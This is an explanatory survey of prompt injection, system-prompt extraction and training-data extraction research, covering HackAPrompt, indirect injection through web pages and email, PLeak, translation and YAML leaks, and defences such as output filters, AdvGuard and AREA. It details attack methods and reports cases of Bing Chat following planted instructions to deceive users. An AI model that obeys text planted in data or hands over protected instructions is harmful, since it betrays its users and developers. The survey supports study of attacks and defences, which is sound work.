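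Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never runs the username as a command. Willison hoped for something similar for language models. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for instructions and input, but an order in the input field could still override the instructions. Four days after the first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted having no reliable solution. By April 2023, Willison thought that separating instructions from input would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models were built.

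People soon tried the attack on a real product, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They got it to repeat nonsense, describe its instructions and threaten the president.

### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks worked. They distinguished two types. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model abandon its task and print a chosen phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print the application's instructions, which a developer may want to keep secret.

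They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and put an attack where the user's text would go. They built the attacks from interchangeable parts, which let them vary one at a time. The parts included the wording of the command, the phrase to print and a row of characters separating the attack from the text before it.

The widely quoted success rates of 58.6% for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking depend on the settings. Goal hijacking succeeded in 43.6% of attempts without the row of characters and in 58.6% with the best of the three lengths tested. Its success rate also varied with the phrase: 58.6% for one hostile phrase, 49.3% for another and 70.0% for a harmless one. For prompt leaking, the first wording tested succeeded in only 2.9% of attempts.

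Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their attacks succeeded in 58.6% of attempts against the newest version of GPT-3 they tested, and in 13.8% to 30.5% of attempts against the other four. A model that is better at following its developer's instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. But the trend among the other four was uneven, with the second smallest almost as vulnerable as the largest, so the conclusion rests mainly on one model.

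### The HackAPrompt competition

In 2023, a competition called HackAPrompt tested the same weakness on a much larger scale. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to attack three models, including ChatGPT, for prizes worth $37,500 (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). Each of the ten challenges had a prompt for an ordinary task, such as translation or storytelling. Contestants could replace only the user's part of the prompt, and had to make the model print an exact phrase or reveal a hidden key. These goals let a program judge success, and nobody had to produce harmful text.

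The organisers had followed the best practices of the time and thought their prompts were robust. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days but never solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input.

Some solutions relied little on persuasive wording. ChatGPT often kept writing after it printed the required phrase, which did not count as a success, so one team added thousands of filler tokens to its prompt to leave room in the model's context for a reply of only about five tokens. Another challenge put a backslash before every character of the input, which split English words into letters that the model could hardly read. Contestants got around this by writing in Chinese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

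In the competition, 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts that contestants formally submitted worked, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 they tried on the practice page. Contestants mostly submitted attacks they had already seen succeed, and the practice figure includes all their failed drafts, so neither figure gives the chance that a new attacker's first attempt will work. The number of challenges beaten, nine, is more informative, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

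Schulhoff and colleagues also catalogued 29 attack techniques and concluded that defences written into the prompt do not work. They count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but a jailbreak gets round a model's restrictions on content, while an injection replaces someone else's instructions with the attacker's. A later survey of injection techniques, *SoK* (2026), notes that most of the 29 describe how an attacker builds the text rather than how it reaches the model.

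### When the attacker is not the user

In these early tests, the attacker typed directly into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. Such attackers take over only their own session, so they mostly embarrass the application's owner or learn the application's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a more dangerous form, indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that somebody else's model then reads, for example when the victim asks for a summary.

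An attacker can publish the text where a search will find it, using the usual tricks for raising a page's rank, or email it straight to a chosen person's assistant. A website can also add text to a passage that visitors copy, so that they paste the instructions into a chatbot themselves.

Attackers can also hide the instructions. They can put them in web page comments that browsers do not display, or plant only a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In one test, Greshake and colleagues encoded the instructions as a string of letters and digits that a person could not read at a glance. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, decoded the string and followed the instructions.

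They sorted the possible harms into six groups, adapting categories from computer security. The table gives an example of each from their tests. They built the test applications themselves around OpenAI's models, with tools such as search, email and a memory.

| Threat | Example | Where they showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The model coaxes users into giving their real names | Bing Chat and a test application |
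| Fraud | It says the user has won a gift card and must verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | It forwards the planted instructions to everyone in an address book | Test application |
| Intrusion | It fetches new orders from the attacker's server before each reply | Test application |
| Manipulated content | It denies that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of availability | It performs long hidden tasks until the session times out | Bing Chat |

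In a second example of intrusion, the model saved part of the attack to its memory. After the researchers reset the model, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the saved text and came under the attacker's control again.

The planted text often gave only a goal. For example, it instructed Bing Chat to learn the user's name without arousing suspicion. In one session, the chatbot began with small talk about the next day's plans, learned that the user was a journalist and then asked whether they wrote under their real name. Bing Chat ended the session when users typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text planted on a web page.

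To avoid harming anyone, the researchers kept these instructions off public web pages, where other people's chatbots might have read them. Instead, they opened pages stored on their own computers in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the instructions from a sidebar. The test applications used prepared web pages and emails and could not contact real systems.

The study showed that these harms were possible in early 2023, but it measured no success rates, so it did not establish how likely they were. Greshake and colleagues thought success rates would be hard to measure in open conversations, where the result depends on what the user asks and how convincing the model is over several replies. They report that the instructions often worked on the first attempt, and they left in their spelling mistakes to show how little skill this took. The attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that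 suggests code, worked less well. Instructions hidden in a software package could influence it, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes the mixing of instructions and data in one channel to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The shared channel makes it possible for a model to confuse the two, but does not fully explain why it does. Chat software now tags each part of the context with its role, such as system prompt, user message or tool output. Developers train models to obey users and to treat tool output, including web pages, as information only. A model could in principle rely on these tags, which an attacker normally cannot change.

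Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models instead judge the source of a passage mainly by how it sounds. To test this, they built probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the numbers inside a model. They took passages of ordinary web text and put the same passages inside each of five role tags. They then trained a probe to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with internal state *h_t*, the probe gives a probability that they call Userness:

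$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. If models relied on the tags, Userness should have fallen to about zero. Across four models it stayed between 76% and 88%, while the probability of tool output never rose above 20%. The style of the text affected Userness much more than the tag did.

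A similar test may explain why models tend to neglect the later parts of long system prompts. The further into the context a token was, the less its internal state resembled that of system text, and adding more system tags did not change this.

Ye and colleagues then linked these measurements to attacks. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained an order to upload a secret file. The order stayed the same, but they wrote 212 framings for it, some of which simply stated that the order came from the user. Those statements raised Userness more than any other framing. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Userness also predicted success among framings that claimed the same source. The researchers found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could gain the authority of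 that reasoning in a similar way.

These results fit the proposed explanation well, but they do not fully prove it. The researchers changed Userness by changing the words around the order, and those words could also make a model more likely to follow it for other reasons. A stronger test would alter the internal signal directly and leave the text alone. The probes also measure each role along a single direction in the model's internal space, so they could miss the true tag if the model still records it in some other form. The conclusion that role boundaries "dissolve" inside models therefore goes further than the measurements. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

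Ye and colleagues also believe that current models that resist injection do so by recognising familiar types of attack, such as a request for a file of passwords, rather than by recognising that an order came from a web page. Recognising the source would protect a model against new attacks, while recognising familiar attacks would fail when an attacker found an unfamiliar wording. Their evidence is indirect, because the probes show only that models identify sources poorly. They add that people who adapt their attacks often defeat models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests.

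### How close is the link to the reading tests?

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues attacked reading comprehension models with SQuAD triggers of length ten, chosen to match the length of Jia and Liang's added text. They were already warning that an attacker could edit a web page to control the answers of a search engine or home assistant. Indirect injection also works through text that the model reads and a stranger can change.

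A planted instruction also meets both of Jia and Liang's conditions for an adversarial example, because it leaves the original paragraph intact and does not change the right answer to the user's question. Li and colleagues' formulas for standard and adversarial accuracy have the same form as Jia and Liang's. Greshake and colleagues place prompt injection within research on the security and robustness of machine learning, and the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats it as an adversarial attack. Researchers still use question-answering tests to study it. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) tests models on simple multiple-choice questions that contain an instruction to choose a particular option, and warns that a student could hide a similar instruction in homework that a model will mark.

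But the name "prompt injection" and much of the early thinking about it came from computer security. Willison started from attacks on databases, and mentioned Wallace and colleagues' triggers only as further reading that someone else had suggested. Direct injection also has no real counterpart in the reading tests, where the person asking the question is never the attacker.

Greshake and colleagues also say that prompt injection takes less skill than earlier attacks, which usually needed optimisation and some knowledge of the model. This is true of universal triggers but less so of distractors, since AddOneSent needed neither.

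The more important difference is how the two attacks work. A distractor works because a system misreads the evidence, so better reading should weaken it. An injection can succeed even on a model that reads perfectly, because it exploits the model's ability to follow instructions. Progress on SQuAD therefore gave no assurance against prompt injection, which is better described as a new attack that also works through text the model reads than as a stronger version of the old one.

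If Ye and colleagues are right, both attacks work because the model relies on what text resembles instead of checking what it is. The systems of 2017 accepted a false answer because the words around it resembled the question, and newer models accept a false instruction because it resembles something a user would write. But a reader can reject the date of the Elm Bridge using the paragraph alone, whereas the wording of an instruction can't prove who wrote it.

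## How can an application's hidden instructions be extracted?

An attacker can make an application reveal its system prompt, an attack that Perez and Ribeiro called prompt leaking and researchers now often call prompt extraction. The system prompt usually gives the model a role, sets rules for its replies and describes the tools it can call. Many companies build products on a model that anyone can rent, so the system prompt may be most of what sets a product apart. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that developers had hidden the prompts of 55% of 7,165 applications on Poe, a chatbot platform.

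*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts that more than 1,000 applications leaked. Every prompt showed how its application worked, which would help a competitor copy it. Some also exposed more sensitive material, including private documents or similar content (4.7%), the developer's personal details (2.9%) and access credentials (1.6%). A popular travel planner's prompt contained the developer's key for a mapping service, which anyone who read the prompt could have used.

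A leaked prompt can also help an attacker with the next attack. In Yang and colleagues' collection, 5.1% of the prompts described workflows and tools, and 0.8% contained rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. An attacker who knows those rules could word an attack to avoid them. Yang and colleagues also cite a reported flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, where an attacker could use the leaked prompt to exploit a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files.

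OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, takes the opposing view that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control (quoted in Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*). On this view, the mistake in the travel planner was putting the key in the prompt, whether or not the model could hide it. Companies disagree about how serious a leak is. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings to six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four acknowledged the reports without rating them.

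OWASP's advice works for keys, which a developer can store elsewhere. It helps less when the prompt itself is the product, because the model has to read the prompt to follow it.

### Asking directly, and what counts as success

The simplest attack is to ask the model to repeat its hidden instructions. For *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) wrote five such requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Running the whole set against one hidden prompt cost less than a dollar on GPT-4.

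They scored the results in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt *p* to appear word for word in the attacker's guess *g*. An approximate match uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

$$\frac{|\text{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \geq 0.9$$

If a prompt has 50 tokens and the guess contains 45 of them in order, the guess just passes.

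Across 11 models and three collections of prompts, the attack recovered approximate copies of 68% to 95% of the prompts and exact copies of 43% to 74%. For GPT-4, the figures were 86% and 63%. The difference matters when a prompt contains a key, which a thief needs in full, but a competitor copying a chatbot can tolerate a few wrong words. The two rates can be far apart. On a collection of role descriptions, the smallest Llama 2 chat model leaked 76.5% of prompts approximately but only 14.4% exactly.

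In these tests, the models had no instructions to keep their prompts secret. Other attacks are designed to bypass such instructions, or a filter that checks the reply for the prompt.

### Translation, formatting and repeated requests

Microsoft had instructed Bing Chat not to discuss its instructions, and a request for them in English failed. Zhang and colleagues asked for the text in Japanese, translated the reply back into English, and got what appeared to be the full prompt. They suspected that a filter was blocking word-for-word copies, which a Japanese version could get past because it shares almost no words with the original.

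Asking a model to put its instructions in another format can work in a similar way. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote system prompts containing sensitive details and kept 46 that seven models would not reveal when asked directly. They then asked for the same text in various encodings. Requests for YAML, a format for configuration files, leaked 50% to 96% of the prompts, depending on the model. Requests for Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, leaked only 4% to 26%. Sahu and colleagues think the models treat a request for YAML as an ordinary formatting job. They count even a fragment or a paraphrase as a leak, so these rates are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures.

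Asking more than once also helps. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024), the attacker first added a request for the prompt to an ordinary question, then challenged the model's reply, to exploit its tendency to give way to users, and asked again. The average success rate rose from 17.7% on the first turn to 86.2% on the second. When the first message didn't include the request, a second message containing only the challenge succeeded about 20% of the time, and one containing both the challenge and the request succeeded more than 50% of the time.

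### How PLeak searches for a query

PLeak replaces the handwritten request with an optimised one. The attacker cannot compute gradients for somebody else's application, so Hui and colleagues use a model with public weights as a stand-in and give it a small set *D* of sample system prompts. They then search for a query *q* that makes the stand-in repeat the first *t* tokens of each prompt *e*, by lowering the loss

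$$\mathcal{L}(q,t) = -\sum_{e \in D} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(e_i \mid e \oplus q,\; e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1})$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the query follows the prompt. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the next token of the prompt after reading both the prompt and the query and repeating the earlier tokens.

The program starts with random tokens. It shortlists replacements using HotFlip's first-order estimate, then picks the one with the lowest actual loss. It initially targets only the first 30 or 50 tokens of each prompt and gradually extends the target, because a model that has started to repeat a text tends to continue. For a model with seven billion parameters, the search takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

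The attacker then sends several finished queries to the real application and keeps the longest text that any two replies share. The queries can also make the model alter its output in a reversible way, for example by adding a fixed prefix to every sentence. The altered text gets past a filter that looks for exact sentences, and the attacker removes the prefix afterwards.

Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on 50 Poe applications whose prompts were public, so they could check the results. PLeak recovered 68% of the prompts exactly with four queries and 42% with one. Zhang and colleagues' requests recovered 20%, and Perez and Ribeiro's recovered 2%.

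The comparison may overstate the value of optimisation. On a looser measure that allows extra text around the prompt, PLeak scored 72% and Zhang and colleagues' handwritten requests scored 24%. But Hui and colleagues attribute about 50 points of PLeak's score to the altered output, which the handwritten requests did not use. Without it, PLeak might have scored no higher than those requests.

The Poe prompts were also short, averaging 97 tokens. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a baseline attack was less accurate when prompts were longer and more structured, and when the application processed the model's output before showing it. Results on simple chatbots may therefore overstate how accurately an attacker can copy a complex agent's instructions.

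### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model can also make up a plausible system prompt, and a real attacker has no original to check it against. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the replies with one another. If differently worded requests produce the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up.

They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions from known prompts. It reads one extraction, *eᵢ*, together with the others from the same application, and predicts what share of the true prompt *eᵢ* contains. Because the order of the other extractions can affect this prediction, they average it over different orders π:

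$$P(e_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(e_i \mid \pi(e_{j \neq i}))\big]$$

The attacker picks the extraction with the highest confidence as the guess. When that confidence was at least 90%, the guess was correct more than 90% of the time, except on the small model Alpaca 7B, where it was correct about 80% of the time.

Agreement between extractions is weaker evidence about individual sentences than about the prompt as a whole. Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with a version made public nine days earlier. Most of the text matched, but three sentences were missing and one was new. Because extractions in several languages agreed, they thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime. But the model might instead have left out the same sentences each time, and agreement between replies cannot rule that out.

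An attacker who has a good copy of the prompt can also try to identify the model behind the application. Zhang and colleagues gave the extracted prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose replies most resembled the application's. This method identified the correct model for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

### How often do current applications and models leak?

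*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) examined 14,904 custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people build on ChatGPT and offer in OpenAI's store. Serpa and colleagues found that 92.2% of them were vulnerable to prompt extraction, but this figure does not measure how much of each prompt an attacker could recover.

Yang and colleagues' study from June 2026 covers a wider range of products, with 200 applications from each of six platforms (OpenAI's store, Poe and four Chinese or Chinese-owned services). They sent each application a set of publicly known extraction requests, repeating each request ten times. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten replies to the same request matched in wording or meaning and two researchers agreed that the content was the application's prompt. Of the 1,200 applications,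 1,064 leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an order not to disclose them. The researchers could not see the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak, so the exact failure rate of such orders is unknown. But even if all 136 prompts contained one, about 80% of the applications with such an order would still have leaked.

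In a narrower test in November 2026, Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code, and only an exact copy counted. The agent obtained it from 296 models. Another 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio, so the success rate among usable models was 86%. Many of the successful requests asked for a translation of the instructions, most often into French. The agent tried French first, however, so this does not show that French works better than other languages.

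The 50 models that did not reveal the code were mostly recent ones from large companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In about 2,700 further conversations, mainly with models that had not yet revealed their codes, the agent obtained only one more code. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5 did not reveal the code but the later GPT-5.4 did. These results don't show how often a model would reveal the code, or whether different attempts would have worked on the models that didn't. The code had no stated purpose, and a model might be less likely to reveal something it recognised as a password.

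*Just Ask* (January 2026) reported a less reassuring result. A coding agent extracted system prompts from all 41 models it tested, in an average of 2.8 turns, although closed models from the leading companies required more elaborate methods. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a model can describe its instructions and still withhold a code it was instructed to protect.

### Orders not to disclose, and rewording them

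The easiest defence is to add an order to the system prompt, but results so far show that this guarantees little. When Hui and colleagues tested it, PLeak still recovered 90.6% of the prompts in one collection, and the model repeated the order along with the rest of the prompt. Putting the prompt in quotation marks lowered the rate to 48.5%, but PLeak had not been optimised for prompts in that form.

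The wording of the confidentiality instruction matters. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite vague confidentiality statements as explicit rules that forbade partial disclosure and took priority over any user request. Leaks through YAML fell from 61% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 89% to 54% for Llama 3 8B.

They used the same encodings before and after the change, so no attacker adapted to the new wording. They also did not measure whether the change made the applications worse at their normal work. Serpa and colleagues' system prompt already forbade disclosure through translation, poetry, riddles and games, but most models still revealed the code.

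### Checking the output

An application can compare each reply with its hidden prompt before sending it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever five consecutive words matched. This cut the success rate of their original extraction requests to zero on the three models they tried, including GPT-4.

An attacker can try to get hidden instructions past an output filter by telling the model to put a symbol between words or to encipher its answer. A better model gives the attacker more ways to disguise the output. The filter still stopped almost every attempt on Alpaca 7B, which could not follow these instructions well, but on the largest Llama 2 model the attack recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts, depending on the collection. Nearly all the successes came from the inserted symbols, because none of the models could apply the cipher reliably.

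Hui and colleagues found a similar weakness in a filter that deleted whole sentences of the prompt from replies. With the filter in place, handwritten requests recovered none of the Poe applications' prompts exactly, but PLeak, with its altered output, still recovered 30%.

### Detecting the queries

A detector can instead examine the user's input. General injection detectors may miss extraction queries, because a request to repeat or reformat text need not tell the model to abandon its task. One such detector, DataSentinel, caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries in Yang and colleagues' tests.

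*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, a specialised detector that first scores each query separately and blocks obvious attempts. It then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so a long series of rephrased requests forms a large, tightly linked group. When a group's total similarity is unusually high, a neural network examines how its queries are linked to decide whether it looks like an attack or ordinary work, such as repeated editing of a document.

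In streams where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. Nayan and colleagues also placed it between two automated attackers and their targets. The attackers were PLeak and LeakAgent, the latter of which trains a model to find successful queries. Exact recovery of the prompt fell to at most 1%, and recovery with extra text around it fell to at most 9%.

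These attackers could react to replies and refusals, but Nayan and colleagues did not design new attacks around AdvGuard's known weaknesses. The second stage needs at least 30 linked queries, so only the first stage protects against the many attacks described above that succeed in one or two messages. Nayan and colleagues also sent the target all the candidate queries that PLeak generated during its search, although a real attacker would send only the finished ones. Every query in the evaluation was in English, whereas more than half of the successful attacks in Serpa and colleagues' study used another language.

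### Changing what the model attends to

Yang and colleagues investigated why models disclose their hidden instructions despite being told not to. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In three small models, successful attacks tended to shift attention away from the order not to disclose and towards the attacker's request, often starting with the first word of the reply.

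Their defence, AREA, places a soft prompt after the protective order. A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors that the model processes like token embeddings, although they do not correspond to words. Training rewards attention to the protective order, a fixed refusal when someone asks for the hidden instructions, and unchanged replies to ordinary users. Because training rewards refusal directly, AREA's success does not prove that attention causes the leaks.

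The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model scored leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10, where lower leakage and higher usefulness are better. PromptKeeper checks replies for signs of a leak, while PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written system prompt with learned numbers.

| Defence | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Order not to disclose | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
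| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Replacing the written prompt protects it best but makes the application less useful. AREA protects the prompt slightly less but keeps most of the application's usefulness.

Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Queries designed to distract the model from the protective order, or to avoid the expected refusal, scored between 6.09 and 7.54 for leakage without a defence and at most 1.34 with AREA. A language model that kept revising its queries after seeing the replies did slightly better over time.

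In the hardest test, the best queries were selected by comparing the replies with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity in meaning to the prompt reached about 0.67, where identical texts score 1. Most of the leaked text was paraphrase. A real attacker would already need the prompt to select queries this way, so this result is a worst case, but it shows that AREA's protection weakens under a strong enough search.

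### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of the system prompt. The travel planner could have stored its key in ordinary program code and called the mapping service whenever the model requested a route. An attacker who recovered the whole prompt would then learn that the tool exists but would not get the key. Unlike the other defences, this one doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's query is, because the model cannot output a key it has never received. It does not stop a competitor from copying the rest of the instructions.

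## Can prompts make a model reveal its training data?

A model can reveal a key that was in its training data even if the key is not in the system prompt. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token of each training text more probable. Some texts become so probable that the model can later reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Prompting a model to output such text is called training-data extraction.

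A developer can remove a hidden prompt or a private email from the context it leaks from. Memorised training text is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate passage to delete. It can also come out in a conversation that contains no secret. Models memorise only part of their training data, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

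### Recall, near-recall and invention

Verbatim recall repeats a training text word for word, while approximate recall changes a few words. A model can also invent plausible text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote a sword fight with the right characters in a suitable style, but none of its text matched the novel closely enough to count as recall.

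Short matches are weak evidence of memorization, because a good model can guess a common phrase. Researchers usually require 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of guessing by running the same test on text the model has never seen. OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall at that length was just good prediction. Researchers can also use this comparison to identify prompts that give away the answer, since a model asked to repeat a sentence copies seen and unseen text equally well.

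Exact matching misses training data that a model recalls only approximately. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 suggesting that comparing meanings can find leaks that comparing strings misses.

### How researchers extracted text from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) developed the basic method on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They needed only the model's outputs and its token probabilities.

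1. **Generate.** They produced 200,000 samples in each of three ways: with no prompt, with extra randomness at the start, and with a prompt of 5 to 10 tokens from a web page.
2. **Rank.** They sorted each set by six different signs of memorisation.
3. **Check.** They took 100 highly ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations and searched the web for them. OpenAI then compared the samples with GPT-2's training data.

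The simplest sign is low perplexity, which means that the model found the text easy to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, where *f* is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. But a phrase repeated over and over also has low perplexity. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2 with a reference, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 that could memorise less. These numbers are invented:

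| Sample | Perplexity, large model | Perplexity, small model | Ratio of their logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated many times | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A person's contact details | 4 | 64 | 0.33 |
| An ordinary new sentence | 16 | 32 | 0.80 |

Ranking by perplexity alone puts the repeated phrase first, while ranking by the ratio puts the contact details first because only the large model predicts them easily. The file-compression program zlib also worked as a reference, since it shrinks repetitive text too. Among samples generated without a prompt, 9 of the 100 candidates selected by perplexity alone were memorised, compared with 59 of the 100 selected by comparison with zlib.

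Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 (33.5%) contained memorised text. The best combination reached 67%. These rates measure how well the ranking worked, not how often GPT-2 leaks. The candidates came from 600,000 samples, so the confirmed cases are 0.1% of everything generated, and the researchers did not check most of the rest.

Much of the recovered text was harmless, such as news and software licences, but 32 samples contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One 87-character random string came from a single training document, where it appeared ten times. GPT-2 also combined memorised details from unrelated events. It reproduced facts about a real murder but named a victim of a different crime as the killer, so even accurately memorised text can lead to a false and damaging statement.

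### Size, repetition and longer prompts

Carlini and colleagues had also tested GPT-2 on a list of web addresses. The largest model could produce every address that appeared at least 33 times in its training data, while the smallest produced none under the same conditions. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects on GPT-Neo, a family of models with public weights and training data. They gave a model the beginning of a training passage and counted a success if its most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

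Recall rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and it rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the data. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. A GPT-2 model of similar size to one of the GPT-Neo models, but trained on other data, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for GPT-Neo, so better prediction does not explain these results.

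The 40% figure applies only to the test set, which contained far more repeated passages than the training data as a whole. The researchers estimated that the largest model leaks at least 1% of all its training text. The long prompts also came from the training data, which an outsider may not have.

### Extraction from ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the earlier counts were low mainly because people had checked the samples by hand. They automated the check with a searchable index of nine terabytes of web text. In a billion tokens generated by GPT-2, they found 165,628 different 50-token sequences that also occurred in the index.

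ChatGPT, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's paid interface, at first seemed much safer. With ordinary requests, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to passages copied from its training data. The researchers then found a kind of request that made it stop writing in its chat style and produce raw text, some of it memorised. This raised the rate about 150-fold, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different training examples. The longest was over 4,000 characters.

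The researchers labelled 15,000 of the outputs for personal information and found memorised personal details in 16.9%. Of the outputs that appeared to contain such details, 85.8% had real ones that they found in the index. The rest may have been invented, or may have been real details from pages missing from the index. The attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the attack.

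### Whole books

Tests on books show that models memorise unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Because they had access to the weights, they could compute the probability of a passage instead of generating text until it appeared. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the whole passage would have a probability of only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

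Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The researchers regenerated almost all of the *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words. Access to a model's probabilities can also reveal memorisation that no attacker could exploit. Cooper and Swanberg's team found that a probability as low as 10^−27 for a 50-token passage can be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorised it, although nobody could expect to obtain the passage by sampling.

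Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial chat models in August and September 2025, using only the companies' ordinary paid interfaces. They supplied the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. The score counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

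| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

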